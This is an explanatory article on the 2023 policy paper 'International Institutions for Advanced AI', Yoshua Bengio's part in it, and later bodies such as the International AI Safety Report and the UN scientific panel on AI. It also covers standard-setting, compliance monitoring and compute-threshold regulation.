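# Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 paper "International Institutions for Advanced AI"

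## The paper, its argument and Bengio's part in it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and nine colleagues, is a policy paper on how countries might jointly govern advanced AI, which it defines as highly capable, general-purpose AI systems. It describes four possible international bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool technical research on making it safer. The paper sets out the strengths and weaknesses of each body without advocating for any of them.

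Yoshua Bengio, one of the eleven authors, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He helped develop deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. From spring 2023 he warned publicly about the direction of AI development. He recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that he cosigned an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

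### Origin and authors

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 10 July 2023. Google DeepMind announced it a day later in a post by Ho, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (2023). According to the acknowledgements, participants in two seminars, held in September 2022 and June 2023, had discussed early versions. The first seminar took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

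The subject had become fashionable by the time the paper appeared. Klein and Patrick (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recall that in spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Ho granted that civil aviation, particle physics and nuclear power were useful starting points for comparison, but expected AI to be unlike all of them. He wanted to settle first which benefits and risks need international management, then what functions that management requires, and only then which organizations could perform them. The paper follows roughly that order.

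Ho, Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage at OpenAI. The others held university posts: Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal at Oxford, Bengio at Montréal, Gillian Hadfield at Toronto, Allison Carnegie at Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury at Harvard and Margaret Levi at Stanford. Most of the group study politics, law or policy, and Bengio is the only one known mainly for machine learning research. At least four of the eleven worked for companies that the Governance Organization would have to oversee and that the Safety Project would have to ask for access to models. This may have influenced what the paper says companies might agree to, although it also discusses intrusive options such as inspecting data centers.

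### What is known of Bengio's role

Bengio is fourth in the list of authors, but his position gives almost no information about his contribution, because the eight names after Ho, Barnhart and Trager run in alphabetical order, from Bengio to Snidal. The order suggests that the first three led the work. The paper does not state who wrote what, and Ho's announcement lists the Université de Montréal among the partner institutions but names no individual co-author.

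The closest Bengio himself comes to commenting on the paper is linking to it in his testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, fifteen days after it came out. The link in Bengio (2023), *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, is on the last page before his biography. That page contains his call for a worldwide treaty with a supporting UN agency, then his conclusion, which asks for a bold coordinated effort. In either context, the link serves as further reading on international coordination and does not single out any of the four bodies. On an earlier page, where he recommended global minimum standards enforced by national regulators, he linked to a different paper, by Trager and others, on certifying whole jurisdictions. That link leads to a copy on Bengio's own university web pages.

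Bengio did not mention the 2023 paper in his other statements that summer. It is absent from his opening statement, reproduced in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), and from the summary he posted on his blog, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*. His August statement to a working group of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, also omits the paper and refers readers to his testimony for his recommendations (Bengio, 2023, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*). No known later remark by him or a co-author describes his share in the paper.

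Co-authorship ordinarily means assent to a paper's analysis, so it is fair to conclude that in July 2023 Bengio thought the four bodies worth considering and the stated obstacles real. It does not show that any particular idea in the paper was his, or that he wanted all four bodies created, which the paper does not call for. The design of the AI Safety Project was probably not his own preference. The project is modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the fusion experiment, whereas Bengio judged in his testimony that one centralized research center would probably be less efficient than a network of laboratories in several countries. The two positions are compatible, because his testimony concerned countermeasures against rogue AIs and the paper concerns safety research in general.

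### The argument for international governance

Ho and colleagues start from the fact that AI products, and the harms they can cause, cross borders. They write of global externalities, meaning harms to people in other countries who had no say in the decision that caused them. They list automated software development, research in chemistry and synthetic biology, and the generation of text and video as capabilities open to misuse, and add that advanced systems may also fail by accident in ways that are hard to anticipate. National rules may therefore fail even inside the country that adopts them. A government can impose strict tests on developers at home and still find its citizens using a model from a laxer country over the internet, or its companies under attack from malware that such a model helped to write. Bengio used the same reasoning in his August statement, where he wanted countries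 without AI industries to accept international monitoring too, because computer and biological viruses both cross borders.

Competition between states makes matters worse. A state that binds its AI companies may lose business or military advantage to states that do not. Each state then has a reason to undercut the others' commitments, even if all of them would be better off under common rules. An international body could change these incentives by reporting who complies and rewarding compliance, for example with access to technology. But the same competition discourages states from joining such a body or opening their data centers to it. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists the incentives for participation among the main problems of the Governance Organization. The premise about competition therefore supports the need for common rules better than it supports the claim that states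 could agree on them.

The paper also makes a more commercial argument. When every country writes its own rules, companies face differing requirements that slow the spread of useful products. Countries with weak oversight might also lose access to powerful systems if other governments restrict supply to places that regulate them badly. Common standards, and help in applying them, would ease both problems.

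Finally, access to the benefits is unequal. Few societies can afford to develop advanced systems, and many lack the internet service, computing power or trained people to make full use of systems from elsewhere. Private developers may not build for these societies' languages and needs, or set prices they can afford. This premise would hold even if advanced AI posed no danger. It is also in tension with the premise about cross-border harm, because the most powerful systems are likely to be dual-use (usable for both beneficial and harmful ends), so measures to spread access may also spread the means of misuse. Ho calls this tension difficult, and the paper does not resolve it.

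The strength of the argument depends a good deal on how dangerous one takes advanced AI to be. The authors think a Governance Organization could be valuable if the risks of misuse and accident are global in scope and the technical defenses that a country can build alone are not enough. They also note that experts disagree about the most extreme risks, citing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and an opposing editorial in *Nature* that asked people to attend to present harms instead. Someone who agrees with *Nature* can accept nearly everything above about patchwork rules and unequal access, but has less reason to support intrusive monitoring, which is also the part that states would find hardest to accept.

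### Eight functions and four objectives

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" next identifies eight functions that international institutions could perform, in two groups. One group covers research, development and the diffusion of technology, and the other covers making and enforcing rules. A table in the paper assigns the functions to bodies as follows.

| Group | Function | Possible body |
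| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project |
| Science and technology | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Science and technology | Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Science and technology | Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Rules | Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
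| Rules | Support the implementation of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rules | Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rules | Control inputs | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Controlling inputs means restricting the resources needed to build powerful AI, above all the specialized chips used to train and run models. It is the least developed of the paper's eight functions. The paper's description of the Governance Organization covers standards, monitoring and help with implementation, and mentions computing resources mainly as a reward for taking part or as a way to detect large training runs.

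The same table relates the functions to four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonizing regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk factors. These correspond fairly closely to the premises of the argument. Each cell shows whether a function serves an objective, with "maybe" as a possible answer. Only two functions, setting standards and supporting their implementation, serve to harmonize regulation. All eight serve or may serve the objective of safe development and use.

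The row for geopolitical risk factors, for example, covers risks that arise from rivalry, such as a state cutting corners on safety because it fears that another will overtake it. Monitoring compliance gets a "yes", because a state that can see its rival keeping to an agreement has less reason to break it. Controlling inputs also gets a "yes", presumably because a state or company without enough chips cannot get far in a race. Developing and distributing frontier AI both get a "maybe", on the reasoning that if a neutral coalition had its own advanced AI, any one state would lose less by falling behind. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" calls this idea speculative. The remaining four functions get a "no". A government worried mainly about an AI race would therefore look first to the Governance Organization, and to the Collaborative with much less confidence.

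One of the table's negative answers looks too firm. It gives building consensus on risks no role in managing geopolitical risk factors, yet the authors argue elsewhere that broad agreement about the risks may help induce states to accept standards and monitoring. If so, the Commission would contribute to this objective indirectly, by making the monitoring possible. The table is best used as a rough guide to which body does what, and the authors themselves treat the boundaries loosely. They suggest that the Commission and the Safety Project would make an obvious pair, and that the Collaborative could become a leading center for safety research.

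### Reception

Several early accounts of the paper came from its authors and their institutions. After the DeepMind post, the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative listed the paper on 25 July. In August, Ho (2023) summarized it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

The most thorough outside treatment is *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a September 2023 review of the literature on new international bodies for AI. It sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models. The four bodies proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* fall under five of these. The Commission is listed under scientific consensus-building, the Safety Project under international joint research, and the Collaborative under the distribution of benefits or access. The Governance Organization is listed under both the coordination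 of policy and regulation and the enforcement of standards or restrictions, since the paper gives it two very different jobs, helping states to harmonize their rules and checking whether they obey them.

The two remaining models have no counterpart among the four bodies. One is political consensus-building, the work of forums such as the G7 and G20. The other is stabilization and emergency response, in which a body gives early warning of an incident and coordinates the reaction. The second gap seems more serious, since "International Institutions for Advanced AI" puts so much weight on accidents with international consequences.

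In criticizing four of the seven models, Maas and Villalobos also cite the obstacles that Ho and his co-authors had raised against their own proposals. They found few other sustained critiques of the joint research model. Their general complaint about the field was that most proposals are vague and do not specify the attributes an institution would need to be effective. That complaint partly applies to the 2023 paper, which discusses membership, incentives and precedents at some length but gives none of the four bodies a voting rule, a budget or a founding treaty.

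### Would existing institutions do?

A more basic doubt is whether AI needs new institutions at all. Maas and Villalobos describe three alternatives. A large jurisdiction can regulate at home and let the effects spill over to others, as the European Union often does. Lawyers can argue that existing international law already covers AI. Or states can adapt existing organizations. Maas and Villalobos chose to study new institutions, but they warned that the trend in world politics is toward extending old norms and adapting old organizations instead of creating new ones, and that proposals which look back to organizations founded decades ago tend to underestimate this.

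Klein and Patrick developed the point in a Carnegie Endowment working paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). Patrick knew the earlier work, and Ho and his co-authors thank him for comments. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy has one, made up of treaties, scientific panels, funds and clubs of states. Klein and Patrick expected AI governance to take the same form, partly for practical reasons. Work has to proceed on many fronts at once, and some problems require every country to take part, while others require a small group that can move quickly. Codes of conduct and declarations can also take effect years before a treaty is ratified. They thought new institutions would sometimes be necessary, but that states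 would more often extend the mandates of existing ones. The IAEA had already begun work on AI in nuclear power, and the World Health Organization on AI in health.

Klein and Patrick did not present a regime complex as ideal. It leaves gaps and duplicates effort, and a government that dislikes the rules in one forum can turn to another or set up a rival.

The argument mostly fails as an objection to the 2023 paper. It works well against a single "IAEA for AI", but Ho and his co-authors described four bodies with different members and tasks, all of which could fit within a regime complex. They left open whether these bodies should be new or grow out of existing organizations, and stated that they did not claim their grouping was the most promising.

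The two papers disagree mainly about what needs governing. The Carnegie Endowment paper compares AI to electricity, which enters every sector, and argues that each sector's own agency should learn about it. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" is mainly concerned with the small number of very capable general-purpose models that could cause harm on a global scale. Adapting existing agencies helps much less with such models. A health agency can write rules for diagnostic software and an aviation agency for autopilots, but a model that can both write malware and assist with chemistry falls between their mandates. The Carnegie paper is more convincing about politics. It discusses at length the rivalry between the United States and China and the difficulty of ratifying any treaty, whereas "International Institutions for Advanced AI" treats reluctant states largely as a problem of finding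 the right incentives.

For one function, building a shared scientific understanding of AI, even Klein and Patrick found no existing organization that states could adapt. The closest candidate, the Global Partnership on AI, had twenty-nine members and admitted only countries that endorsed a particular set of principles. They expected a new scientific body to come before the other institutions, probably growing out of a report on the state of AI science that governments had commissioned in November 2023, with Bengio in charge.

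## An expert commission to establish the science

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would convene experts to assess the evidence on advanced AI and seek agreement about its opportunities, its risks and ways of managing them. The Commission would only produce assessments, not make rules or run laboratories. The report that governments commissioned in November 2023, which now comes out every year, does this kind of work, as does the scientific panel on AI that the UN has since set up.

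Ho and colleagues saw a need for such a body because experts could disagree more as the effects of advanced AI multiplied. Some dangers may also need an international response before they appear, which is hard to organize without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading. The Commission's reports could cover how AI might support sustainable development, how regulation affects innovation, who gains from the technology and how to manage dual-use capabilities. The paper cites an earlier call, from 2018, for an intergovernmental panel on AI.

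### The climate panel as a model

The main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Member states nominate the experts, who write long reports from the published literature. Government representatives and scientists then agree on the wording of the key documents line by line. Ho and colleagues explain that any amendment must be consistent with the scientific report that the document summarizes. Governments can therefore influence wording and emphasis, but in principle they cannot insert a claim that the science does not support. A government that has approved every line will also find it awkward to dismiss the result later.

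The paper suggests that the Commission could follow the IPCC in aiming to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". For example, the Commission might report how reliably current tests detect a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and leave governments to decide whether to require the tests.

To show how little research a Commission would have had to work with in 2023, the paper cites a recent IPCC assessment, in which 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 scientific papers. The paper gives no equivalent count for AI and says only that research on the risks of advanced AI was relatively scarce. The shortage also makes political interference easier. States choose the IPCC's nominees, but climate science is a mature discipline, which limits how far a nominee can stray from accepted findings. Research on advanced AI had few accepted findings that could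 constrain nominees in this way.

### Objections and replies

Because existing research is thin, the paper proposes that the Commission help build the field. It could hold conferences and workshops, publish research agendas, and write a foundational framework of shared concepts, as the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity did. It should also recruit experts who work at the cutting edge. Roberts, whose work Maas and Villalobos reviewed, raised a harder version of the problem by noting that a long period of scientific groundwork preceded the IPCC. Workshops and research agendas can speed up such groundwork but cannot replace it, and they take time to show results.

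Bak-Coleman and colleagues pointed to another obstacle, restricted access to company data. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but much of the evidence about the most capable AI models is held by the companies that build them. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" does not address this problem in its discussion of the Commission. The closest it comes is suggesting that the Commission be paired with the Safety Project, which would give the Commission some evidence of its own if developers agreed to provide access to their models.

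To limit politicization, Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act on their states' interests. They prefer broad geographic representation in the Commission's main decision-making bodies and a majority of scientists in its working groups. They concede that broad representation may make it harder to reach meaningful agreement on such an uncertain subject.

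"International Institutions for Advanced AI" judges the Commission's objective worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubts that a politically representative body could build consensus effectively. Because AI changes so fast, the paper suggests that scientific advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority may be needed instead. Such panels can publish quickly, but they lose part of what makes the IPCC useful, because governments have less reason to treat the findings as their own.

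### The International AI Safety Report

The countries attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 mandated a report on the science of AI safety. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The writers published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. They then issued two shorter updates, the first in October 2025, before publishing the second full edition on 3 February 2026.

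More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The panel advises Bengio, but the contributing experts had full discretion over the content. The secretariat is part of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

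Each full edition assesses general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2025 edition covered what these systems can do, the risks they pose and techniques for reducing those risks. The UK government stressed when publishing it that it made no policy recommendations, a limit the IPCC also observes.

The research base had grown considerably by 2026. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the British think tank BISI. The reference count is about a tenth of the 14,000 papers in the IPCC comparison, for a much younger and narrower subject, but it is weak evidence of how settled the field is. The 2026 edition reports a high degree of convergence on its core findings among the people who took part, and leaves some questions open. Yann LeCun,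 who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, continues to dismiss the idea that AI threatens human existence.

Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version, although the first edition had named the US Department of Commerce. IISD, a sustainable development institute, lists China but not the United States as a member of the 2026 advisory panel. The reason the US withheld its support is unclear. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it had just done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The report was still published, but the lack of US support weakens its claim to express a shared international understanding, because most of the leading developers are American.

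### The UN's scientific panel

The UN body has a broader mandate and a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, of 26 August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Each year the panel must produce one summary report that synthesizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it may add briefs on particular themes. The resolution excludes military AI and requires the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel presents its reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. It cannot set rules or enforce standards, and the resolution gives it no power to demand data from companies.

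Anyone could apply to join, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended a list of 40 to the General Assembly, after giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states, as the resolution required. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

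In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, two of whom are American. The United States requested the vote and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's ties to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. The politicization that "International Institutions for Advanced AI" warned of was therefore present from the start, but it did not prevent the panel from forming.

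Bengio is a member of the panel and co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The members elected them at their first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but Bengio does not represent Canada in the role. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, where he has no co-chair.

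The panel first met in person in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act. Ho and colleagues had used much the same reasoning to argue for a Commission. An assessment body cannot remove this dilemma, because somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, which Mila says will be held in New York in May 2027.

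Panel members were also among the roughly 150 people expected at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes a meeting co-hosted by Barbados and the UN, with ministers, company leaders and heads of national AI safety institutes also due to attend. The organizers planned no negotiated outcome. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked there for the framework, a shared understanding of emerging risks and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. The panel's mandate covers building a shared understanding of risks, but evaluating systems would take it beyond synthesizing existing research.

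### How the two bodies compare with the 2023 design

The UK traces the International AI Safety Report to the Bletchley summit. The UN traces its panel to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among member states, and to the recommendations of an earlier advisory body. Neither account mentions the 2023 paper. The phrase "policy-relevant" isn't evidence of the paper's influence either, because the IPCC used it long before. Comparing the paper with later events can show how well its analysis fits them, but not that the paper caused them.

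| | Commission on Frontier AI, as proposed | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Scientists predominate in working groups; broad geographic representation in decision-making bodies | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts from all UN regions under two co-chairs |
| Role of states | Possibly nomination of experts and line-by-line approval | Nominate advisers to the chair | Appoint members through the General Assembly |
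| Scope | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Speed | No set schedule | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between | Annual report, with optional briefs |

Governments do not approve the text of either body's reports, which is the biggest departure from the IPCC. The 2023 paper had offered line-by-line approval as an option for a Commission whose main concern was legitimacy. Under the IPCC's procedure, a dissenting government can hold up the text, so the absence of this step explains how the 2026 safety report could appear on schedule without American support. The UN does not review its own panel's reports either. The panel's standard of agreement is also looser than the IPCC's. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has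 to endorse every point.

This independence was deliberate but disputed. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel and a larger say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any such channel. The final resolution left out the panel's working methods. A plenary of all member states sets the IPCC's rules, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, according to the same article. At the appointment vote, the United Kingdom urged the panel's members to publish their procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreement.

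The paper's discussion of politicization leaves out the influence that companies and donors can have on a panel, even one insulated from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. This is almost unavoidable under the paper's advice to recruit people at the cutting edge, since so many of them work in industry. Funding is a separate problem, because the General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, including from companies and foundations. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, but they give a government that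 dislikes the findings a reason to reject them.

Both bodies are far faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six to seven years, but they may still not be fast enough. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports and more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle, which makes the IPCC's timetable unusable for AI. Interim updates and thematic briefs help fill the gap between annual reports, but the Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the UN panel's briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny.

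The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope than the commission the paper proposes. It concentrates on risks and their mitigation and gives little space to how AI might help poorer countries. The UN panel has a broader scope than the proposed commission, covering education, agriculture, culture and children's safety as well as control of AI systems, so its 40 members have to spread their attention much more widely.

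The safety report is closer to the paper's fallback, a lighter panel that can work quickly. The UN panel is closer to the full Commission because nearly all the world's governments had a vote on its membership. It is not yet permanent. Its members' terms end in February 2029, and the General Assembly may decide in a 2027 review whether to continue it. Because Bengio heads both, it should be easier to divide the work between them, but agreement between their reports is weaker evidence of a scientific consensus than it would be if they had entirely separate leaders.

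## An organization to set standards and monitor compliance

A scientific panel can warn governments of a danger, but it cannot require anyone to act. Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and possibly monitor compliance. Governments could run it alone or with companies and civil society groups. The paper treats harmonizing regulation and monitoring compliance as separate objectives because asking a state to adopt a standard is very different from asking it to let outsiders check its compliance. The weight the Organization should give each objective depends on the problem it is meant to solve.

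### Harmonizing regulation

Common standards would save each national regulator from working out for itself which tests and safeguards a powerful model needs. If ten countries accepted the same test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer could run it once instead of ten times. Common standards would also put pressure on governments that have done nothing and make later agreements easier to negotiate. The Organization would help countries with few AI specialists apply the standards.

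Several existing organizations do similar work, including the International Telecommunication Union for communications, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for air travel, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for controls on money laundering. This work requires little coercion as long as governments want the same result and mainly lack expertise or money.

### Three degrees of monitoring

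Monitoring becomes necessary when a state can gain by letting its companies ignore the rules. The paper's precedents run from least to most intrusive.

| Form of monitoring | Precedent | What outsiders see | Equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reporting | Paris climate agreement | A state's own account of its compliance | Registration of large training runs |
| Review of national regulators | ICAO, FATF, International Maritime Organization | Whether a state has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, enforces them | Review of a country's AI regulator |
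| Inspection | IAEA nuclear safeguards | The facilities themselves | Detection and inspection of large data centers |

Reviewing regulators is a practical compromise because the reviewers deal with one authority per country, which supervises the companies. Trager and others applied the same idea when they proposed certifying whole jurisdictions, in the paper that Bengio cited to the Senate. The approach works badly when the government is the developer or is secretly helping one.

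Ho and colleagues are cautious about inspection. They report that some observers have asked whether it might be necessary, but they call the likeness to IAEA safeguards partial and warn that agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The likeness is partial because nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and measurable, while a hall of AI chips looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. To learn what the chips had computed, an inspector would need access to records, code or the model itself, which companies and armed forces are especially keen to protect.

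### Why a state might join

The paper's most concrete incentive comes from aviation. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" explains that states keep out flights from countries that lack ICAO certification, and suggests they could likewise restrict imports of AI from countries that the Governance Organization had not certified. In practice, ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and individual governments decide which foreign airlines to restrict. This is encouraging for AI because the Organization would only have to publish credible findings for importing countries to act on, and would not need any power to punish.

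Suppose a country's AI companies earn half their revenue abroad, mostly from states that admit only certified AI. Those companies have a reason to press their own government to adopt the standards, since losing these customers would cost more than following the rules. The pressure is much weaker on a country with a very large home market. If the importing states depend on that country's models and have no good substitute, they may even be the ones pressured, to admit uncertified AI. A ban on software is also harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft, because users can reach a foreign model over the internet or download a copy.

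Ho and colleagues also suggest that the Organization could offer money and technical help, or make access to AI technology and compute conditional on taking part. Restricting access to compute could be a strong incentive because a few countries dominate both cloud computing and the supply of advanced chips. But it would have the least influence on those countries themselves, especially the United States. Self-interest is sometimes enough. For example, many states that are not full members of FATF adopt its standards because they see a benefit in doing so.

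### Objections and the paper's replies

International standard-setting is slow, and AI changes quickly. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" suggests that the Organization work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures, and that small groups of leading or like-minded states handle urgent risks at first. The paper acknowledges that a small group of aligned countries can decide more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later, and that the countries left out may include one whose companies are developing the most advanced AI.

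States may also fear that others will sign an agreement and then cheat, especially if it is as consequential as an arms control treaty. Because advanced AI still depends on large amounts of compute, oversight of data centers could reveal major training runs. But Ho and colleagues doubt that states could rely on their own observations, for instance by satellite. States would probably have to negotiate a verification system, which was difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and unsuccessful for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between major rivals to be very difficult, though they think even these rivals could share an interest in safety, and that a regime covering smaller rivalries may be feasible.

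Inspection could expose state secrets to an adversary. Information security rules would partly reduce this risk, and automated monitoring, perhaps using AI, might examine a training run without revealing its contents. For example, software inside a data center might report only whether a run had exceeded an agreed size. Both sides would then need to trust the software, which is a narrower and perhaps more manageable problem.

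Deciding which systems to cover may be the hardest practical problem. Billions of people already use AI, and an organization that tried to supervise all of it would achieve little. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" recommends focusing on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but acknowledges that it is difficult to define which systems qualify. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

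### What falling training costs do to compute controls

Regulators often use compute to draw that line because they can measure it before anyone knows what a new model can do. The weakness of this method is that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to a footnote in the paper. The footnote cites research on image-recognition algorithms and on chip prices. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four.

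*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar rate. It cites estimates that the computation available per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these cut the cost of training to a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.9 each year, or about 15 over two years.

| Estimate | Today | After two years | After four years |
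| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 paper | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | $100 million | about $6.6 million | about $430,000 |

A legal threshold usually counts computing operations. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a model needs, while cheaper chips do not. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for the same performance falls ninefold in two years and 81-fold in four. A regulator who set the threshold just low enough to cover the $100 million run would soon miss new models of equal ability. To keep covering them, the regulator would have to lower the threshold ninefold every two years and supervise many more developers and data centers each time. Cheaper chips add to the difficulty because more people can afford a run of any given size.

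*The Closing Window* (2026) extrapolates this trend and concludes that lowering the threshold no longer helps once small, unmonitored clusters are enough to train catastrophically dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible.

How soon that might happen is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the required compute falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. One of the methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold a year, which would cut the cost of the $100 million run to $1 million in two years even if chip prices didn't change. But the results behind that median range from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. At the twofold rate, the same run would still cost $25 million after two years.

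Some evidence also suggests that small developers gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two innovations whose benefits depend on scale. These are the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If most progress is of this kind, a developer with a small cluster cannot assume its own costs will fall at the headline rate, and compute controls may stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

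The right threshold also depends on whether a given ability stays dangerous. If society can adapt to last year's models, regulators can raise the threshold as the frontier advances and ignore older systems. But an ability to help design a pathogen might remain dangerous however old the model is, and then the threshold has to keep falling. The paper suggests that the world might explore controls on inputs such as chips if falling costs put harmful systems within reach of many actors. By then, the same fall in costs would have made those controls less effective, so they are more useful for delaying the spread of harmful systems than for preventing it permanently.

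### Bengio's own demands

Bengio wanted firmer measures than the paper's "possibly" implies. In his July 2023 testimony, he said that an international treaty and a supporting UN agency "akin to the IAEA" were necessary. He wanted them to standardize access permissions, cybersecurity countermeasures, safety restrictions and fairness requirements worldwide. He also asked for independent audits, licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and the use of criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He argued that scrutiny should exceed that in the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries.

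Under the testimony's proposal, domestic regulators would handle enforcement, and commercial barriers would push other countries to comply. This is closer to how aviation is regulated than to nuclear safeguards, even though the comparison with the IAEA suggests international inspectors.

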